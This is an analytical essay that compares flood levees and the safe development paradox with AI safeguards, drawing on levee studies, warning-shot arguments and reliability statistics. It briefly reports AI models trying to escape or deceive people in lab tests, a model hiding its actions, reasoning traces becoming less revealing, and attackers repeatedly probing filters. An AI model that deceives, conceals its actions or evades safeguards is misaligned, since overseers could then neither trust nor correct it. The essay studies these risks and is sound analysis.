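A safeguard that prevents small failures also removes the chance to learn from them. Some people who want stricter control of AI expect a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, to persuade governments to act. Floods have prompted governments to act before. Congress approved the New Orleans hurricane project within weeks of Hurricane Betsy, and the 1953 flood led to the Dutch standards.

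The best-known doubters want governments to act without waiting for such a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development. The article raises three main doubts.

- The signs may be ambiguous. Models have already tried to escape or deceive people in laboratory tests, and the public response has been close to a shrug.
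- People may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next one.
- A shock may lead to little action. The COVID-19 pandemic drew attention to laboratory safety, but most research that makes viruses more dangerous continued.

The website also gives an example of a warning that worked. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, and six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the moon succeeded. NASA could do this because it understood its spacecraft, whereas AI developers usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Anthropic went a little further with Mythos Preview. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity when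 it hid its actions and found patterns associated with concealment, which help to identify such behaviour but don't fully explain it.

Shocks seem to have the most effect when somebody already has a plan, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when Hurricane Betsy struck. The same website gives the less encouraging example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That government was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some officials had already wanted to overthrow it.

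Nobody can estimate a disaster's effect on policy precisely enough to justify deliberately allowing harm. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would save lives on average if the reforms it prompted cut the chance of a later disaster killing 10 million by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the reaction could easily increase that risk instead, and withholding a safeguard doesn't guarantee that the resulting failure will be small.

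Some philosophers think people may sometimes do what they expect to make things worse, for example to keep a promise. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this moral objection but consider it a desperate way out of the argument. Consent is a stronger objection here, because the climber chose to climb, while most people killed in an AI disaster would have had no say in whether to risk their lives for a lesson.

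People can learn some lessons without a disaster. Anthropic changed its training several times after the Mythos Preview incidents, and OpenAI built a new test after the Hugging Face break-in. Neither company had to leave a safeguard off on purpose to learn from these failures. Pupils in Kamaishi learned to run for high ground in drills, years before the 2011 tsunami.

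## What the cases share and how far the pattern holds

The table below applies the four questions about a defence to each case. "Measured" means counts, records or experiments support the answer directly. "Argued" means someone inferred it from a model, witnesses or reasoning. "Unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

| Case | Did it stop routine harm? | Did more come to depend on it, because of it? | Did people become less alert? | Did it fail abruptly and widely? |
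|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Yes, in 1969 (measured) | Yes, probably modestly (argued) | Little sign, since most people left (measured) | Yes, about 50 breaches (measured) |
| Tarō | Probably, in small tsunamis (argued) | Yes, some homes by the seaward arm (argued) | Some people left late (argued) | Yes, water over every part (measured) |
| Kamaishi | Slightly, in 2010 (argued) | Unknown | Yes, in the mayor's view (argued) | Probably broke up over several waves (argued) |
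| Fudai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, the gate stood (measured) |
| Netherlands | Yes, by calculation (argued) | Yes, faster population growth (measured) | Few households prepare (argued) | Unknown for today's dikes |
| CrowdStrike | Probably (argued) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, 8.5 million computers (measured) |
| Waymo | Yes, fewer injury crashes (measured) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, across one city (measured) |
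| AI safeguards | Yes, in tests (measured) | Yes, by one company's account (argued) | Yes, people tired of approving actions (measured) | Unknown |

The failures are the best documented part, with measured answers in five of the eight cases. Only Tarō fits the pattern on every question, and three of its four answers are argued rather than measured. The answer on growth is measured only for the Netherlands and unknown in four cases. This gap is serious because if a defence neither attracts more people and property nor makes anyone careless, its failure may leave a place no worse off than if nobody had built it. Research on other levees covers far more places and partly fills the gap.

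### Building behind new levees

Georgic and Klaiber (2022, *A Flood of Construction*) compared areas that gained levees with areas that had none, before and after the levees were built. New levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50%. The effect weakened over time but was still present decades later.

Building 50% faster doesn't make exposure 1.5 times as large, because the new houses add to the many already there. Suppose a levee raises growth in the number of houses from 2% to 3% a year. After 20 years the area has about 22% more houses than it would have had without the levee. In the hypothetical levee town, average losses rose only once exposure had more than doubled, so with 22% more houses the town would lose less in an average year but 22% more in its large flood.

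A more recent study covers a longer period, and its results are less clear-cut. The Flood Control Act of 1936 led the Army Corps of Engineers to build levees and floodwalls that protect about 5% of the land in the United States. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) followed city neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010. They compared changes inside and outside the protected areas of the same county, and also among neighbourhoods within a mile of the boundary, where the physical risk of flooding changes gradually but official "protected" status changes abruptly.

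House values rose in protected neighbourhoods by both methods. In 1940, values just inside the boundary were 15 to 21% lower than outside, but they later caught up. In the county comparison, the gain was about 15% in 1960 and about 9% later. The two methods give different results for population. The boundary comparisons suggest that protected neighbourhoods became more crowded and stayed that way. In the county comparison, they had more people and houses for about four decades, then fewer than expected in 2000 and 2010.

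The county comparison also found no significant effect on the total value of housing in protected neighbourhoods, the outcome closest to exposure. Even the rise in house values overstates the extra damage a flood could do, because part of a house's price is for the land, which remains after a flood.

Ouazad and Kahn also simulated what a government should build. A government that couldn't credibly promise to let its levees wear out would build a larger system than one that could, and would draw three to four times as many people onto the flood plain, because they would expect it to keep protecting them. This might help explain why people moved into eastern New Orleans before its levees were finished, although the simulation doesn't cover that case.

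### A simulated Europe

Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020), in *The safe development paradox*, simulated river flooding across the European Union up to 2050 with an agent-based model, a program in which many decision-makers each follow their own rules. Each regional government raises its dikes if the benefits exceed the costs. In one version governments consider this only after a flood, and in another every six years. Households decide whether to flood-proof their homes. Their sense of danger jumps after a flood, then shrinks by more than a third each year without one.

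| In 2050 | Governments wait for a flood | Governments act every six years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual damage to homes | About €10bn | About €4.5bn |
| People in flood-prone areas | 67 million | 76 million |
| Homes flood-proofed or raised, regional average | 39% | 36% |
| Average damage in a 1,000-year flood | – | About 9% higher |

Acting early more than halved the damage in an average year but made very rare floods somewhat worse on average. In a quarter of regions extreme floods did at least 10% more damage, and in a few they did about twice as much. But when the researchers assumed that households judged the risk accurately, as insurance discounts might encourage them to, a 1,000-year flood in the typical region did about 9% less damage than under governments that waited, despite the higher dikes.

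The simulation can't show that the levee effect exists, because Haer and colleagues built it in. They took the population response from an earlier study that compared Dutch municipalities with and without new protection between 1960 and 2000. Its yearly estimates together imply that a municipality had about 11% more people 15 years after the work than it would otherwise have had. A flood reduced the population by only about 1% over the same span. The Dutch estimates were the only suitable data they knew of, so they applied them to the whole continent and treated them as an upper limit. Doubling the response raised the damage from extreme floods by about 6%, and halving it lowered the damage by about 3%.

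In other simulations, the assumptions matter much more. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, varied many of them at once. In a simplified setting, the strength of the levee effect depended mostly on population growth and on how levees fail. In a model of a real coastal community, it depended more on how much households disliked risk. If they are right, nobody can apply an estimate of the levee effect from one town to another without knowing something about the people who live there.

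### Growth and deaths along the Jamuna

The Jamuna river in Bangladesh provides something unusually close to an experiment, because engineers built a long embankment in the 1960s on the west bank only. Shahjadpur, on the protected side, has 1,730 people per square kilometre and has added about 22 a year over the past 30 years. Nagarpur, on the unprotected side, has 1,100 and has added about 10 a year. These figures imply that density grew by about 62% in Shahjadpur and 38% in Nagarpur. If Shahjadpur would otherwise have grown at Nagarpur's rate, the embankment left it with about 18% more people, which is in the same range as the Dutch estimate.

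Two towns on the protected bank show a similar difference. Gaibandha and Sirajganj grew at about the same rate before the embankment, but Sirajganj then grew much faster, especially after engineers raised and reinforced its section in the 1990s. However, Sirajganj is also the larger town, and the government may have given it the better levee because it was already growing.

In 2017 the river rose to its highest recorded level, and floods killed 147 people across Bangladesh. According to government figures, three people per 100,000 died in a protected rural area and one per 100,000 in an unprotected one, although similar shares of the two areas flooded (59% and 55%). In the towns, the rate was two per 100,000 in Sirajganj and one per 100,000 in Gaibandha, which was less protected.

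These rates are weak evidence that levees make rare floods deadlier, because all four together come from fewer than ten deaths. The protected rural area has about 111,000 people and the unprotected one about 146,000. If the rates refer to those residents, there were about three deaths in one area and one or two in the other. Chance alone would produce a split like that at least a fifth of the time if both areas were equally dangerous. The areas also differ in literacy, and nobody has worked out how many people in each were on the land that flooded.

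But the protected areas suffered less damage from ordinary floods, earned more from farming and had better access to electricity. A family choosing between the two banks might reasonably prefer the protected one even if the worst flood there is more dangerous.

### Counting the studies

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025 in *When risk reduction backfires*. They judged that 39 provided conclusive evidence of the levee effect or the safe development paradox. Three reported that the effect was absent or had been reduced, and the other 14 were inconclusive.

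The evidence is less one-sided than 39 supporting studies out of 56 suggests. Twenty-four of the 56 looked only at exposure, such as new buildings or population, and the reviewers argue that exposure alone can't confirm the paradox because people who moved in may also have prepared well. If all 24 are among the 39 supporting studies, only 15 of the supporting studies examined anything else. Exposure-only studies are also becoming more common, making up more than two-thirds of those from 2024 and 2025. Researchers also tend to study places where they suspect an effect, and studies that find nothing are harder to publish.

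The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Brisbane, Australia, living below a dam did not make people feel safe. They remembered earlier floods and kept taking precautions. Elsewhere, people in a protected area rated the risk as low but were no less likely to have insurance or an emergency plan. Along the Po in Italy, building increased on protected land, but researchers couldn't show that the levees had caused it.

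### The missing comparison

All of this research has the same basic weakness, because nobody can observe the same place without its levee. An unprotected neighbour is an imperfect substitute, since governments don't choose where to build levees at random. If they favour places they expect to boom, the comparison exaggerates the effect. But Ouazad and Kahn found a bias that could work the other way, because the American neighbourhoods that later received levees had cheaper houses and lay lower to begin with.

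A levee also affects the unprotected land that researchers compare with the protected side. Suppose ten families who would have built just outside the boundary build inside it instead. The protected side gains ten houses and the other side loses ten, so a comparison shows a gap of 20, although the flood plain as a whole has no more houses than before. If the levee also raises the water outside, as levees on the Illinois and Yazoo did, it may drive people away from the land used as a baseline.

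Even a perfect estimate of urban growth would not show the flood losses. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* measures the spread of cities and acknowledges that a better definition of the levee effect would include the resulting risk. A house on raised ground adds much less to that risk than one at street level, but both look the same in a satellite image. Measuring losses directly means waiting for a flood larger than the design standard, which might come once in the life of a levee. Researchers therefore learn mostly from barriers that the water got past, such as those at New Orleans, Tarō and Kamaishi, while levees that have held for a century attract far less attention. Even along the Tōhoku coast, where one tsunami struck many walls at once, teams using different measures reached different answers.

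Planners can act on the problem without first solving the measurement problem. Nicholas Pinter, a geologist who teaches at UC Davis, said in an interview with the university that levees prevent flood damage locally. He thinks they are the right choice when they protect people and buildings that are concentrated, valuable and already there. He called the levee at Natomas, in the Sacramento area, a "field-of-dreams" levee, meaning one built in the hope that development would follow. A levee around an existing town can still attract newcomers, but most of what it protects was already at risk before it was built.

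### Where AI is easier to protect than a town

None of this research concerns AI, so applying it to AI safeguards is an inference, and the two kinds of defence differ in important ways.

Developers can change software in hours. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, whereas the Dutch expect to spend decades bringing their dikes up to standard. A company can also reduce its reliance on an AI agent overnight by cutting the agent's permissions, far faster than a town can move to higher ground. This advantage is smaller if companies have already let go of the staff who used to do the work. It largely disappears if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall the copies.

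AI safeguards are also much quicker to test than levees or seawalls. If a safeguard passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A developer who wants to show that a filter fails less than once in 10,000 requests needs about 30,000 clean trials, which a computer can run quickly. Showing in the same way that a dike fails less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without a flood. But the result applies only to requests like those in the test.

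Developers could easily give a stronger safeguard to a random half of their customers and compare the two groups. Flood researchers lack such a comparison because no government would protect only a random half of its towns.

### Where AI is harder to protect

A storm surge presses on every part of a levee ring at once, which exposes the weakest part, but surges are rare and don't adapt. People attacking AI safeguards can try thousands of times a day, keep what works and share it. The outside testers who sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests would have had about an even chance of missing a method that works once in 10,000 attempts. Criminals who found that method could then use it repeatedly.

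An adapting hazard also undermines the idea of a return period. Dutch engineers could extrapolate from old tide records because building a dike doesn't change the next storm. Attackers, however, respond to a new filter by changing what they try, so the failure rate a developer measured before release may soon be out of date. A model's ordinary mistakes don't adapt, although training can make misbehaviour harder to see, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became less revealing.

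Copies of a program share its faults, which makes the losses harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 towns, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $1bn flood. It expects to pay $10bn a year and will almost never pay more than $20bn. Now suppose it covers 1,000 companies that rely on one AI safeguard, with a 1% chance each year that the safeguard fails for all of them and each loses $1bn. The average cost is still $10bn a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1tn in the other. One benefit of sharing a program is that a single repair fixes every copy. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could update its whole fleet, whereas engineers have to strengthen a weak floodwall stretch by stretch.

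Failures can also cross borders. A breach floods the land behind one levee, and the government that set the standard usually answers to the people who live there. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers in many countries, and people abroad have no say in how strict an American AI developer's filters are. After a flood, places that stayed dry can send crews and supplies, but a fault that strikes everywhere at once leaves fewer places able to help.

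The last difference is that AI safeguards have no long record behind them. The Dutch had fifty years of tide heights to estimate a 1 in 10,000 year storm from, and Fudai's mayor had local accounts of the 1896 wave. General-purpose AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and each new model can do things the old one couldn't, so the old model's record is only a partial guide. Nobody can yet say what a 100-year AI failure would look like. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting a model's worst answers is perhaps the closest equivalent to the Dutch method, but it doesn't forecast how much damage those answers would do.

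Even a long record of past disasters doesn't guarantee an adequate defence. Tarō had a long record of tsunamis but built its seawall lower than the highest recorded wave. Its builders could have looked up the height of the 1896 tsunami, though, while AI developers have no comparable figure to consult.
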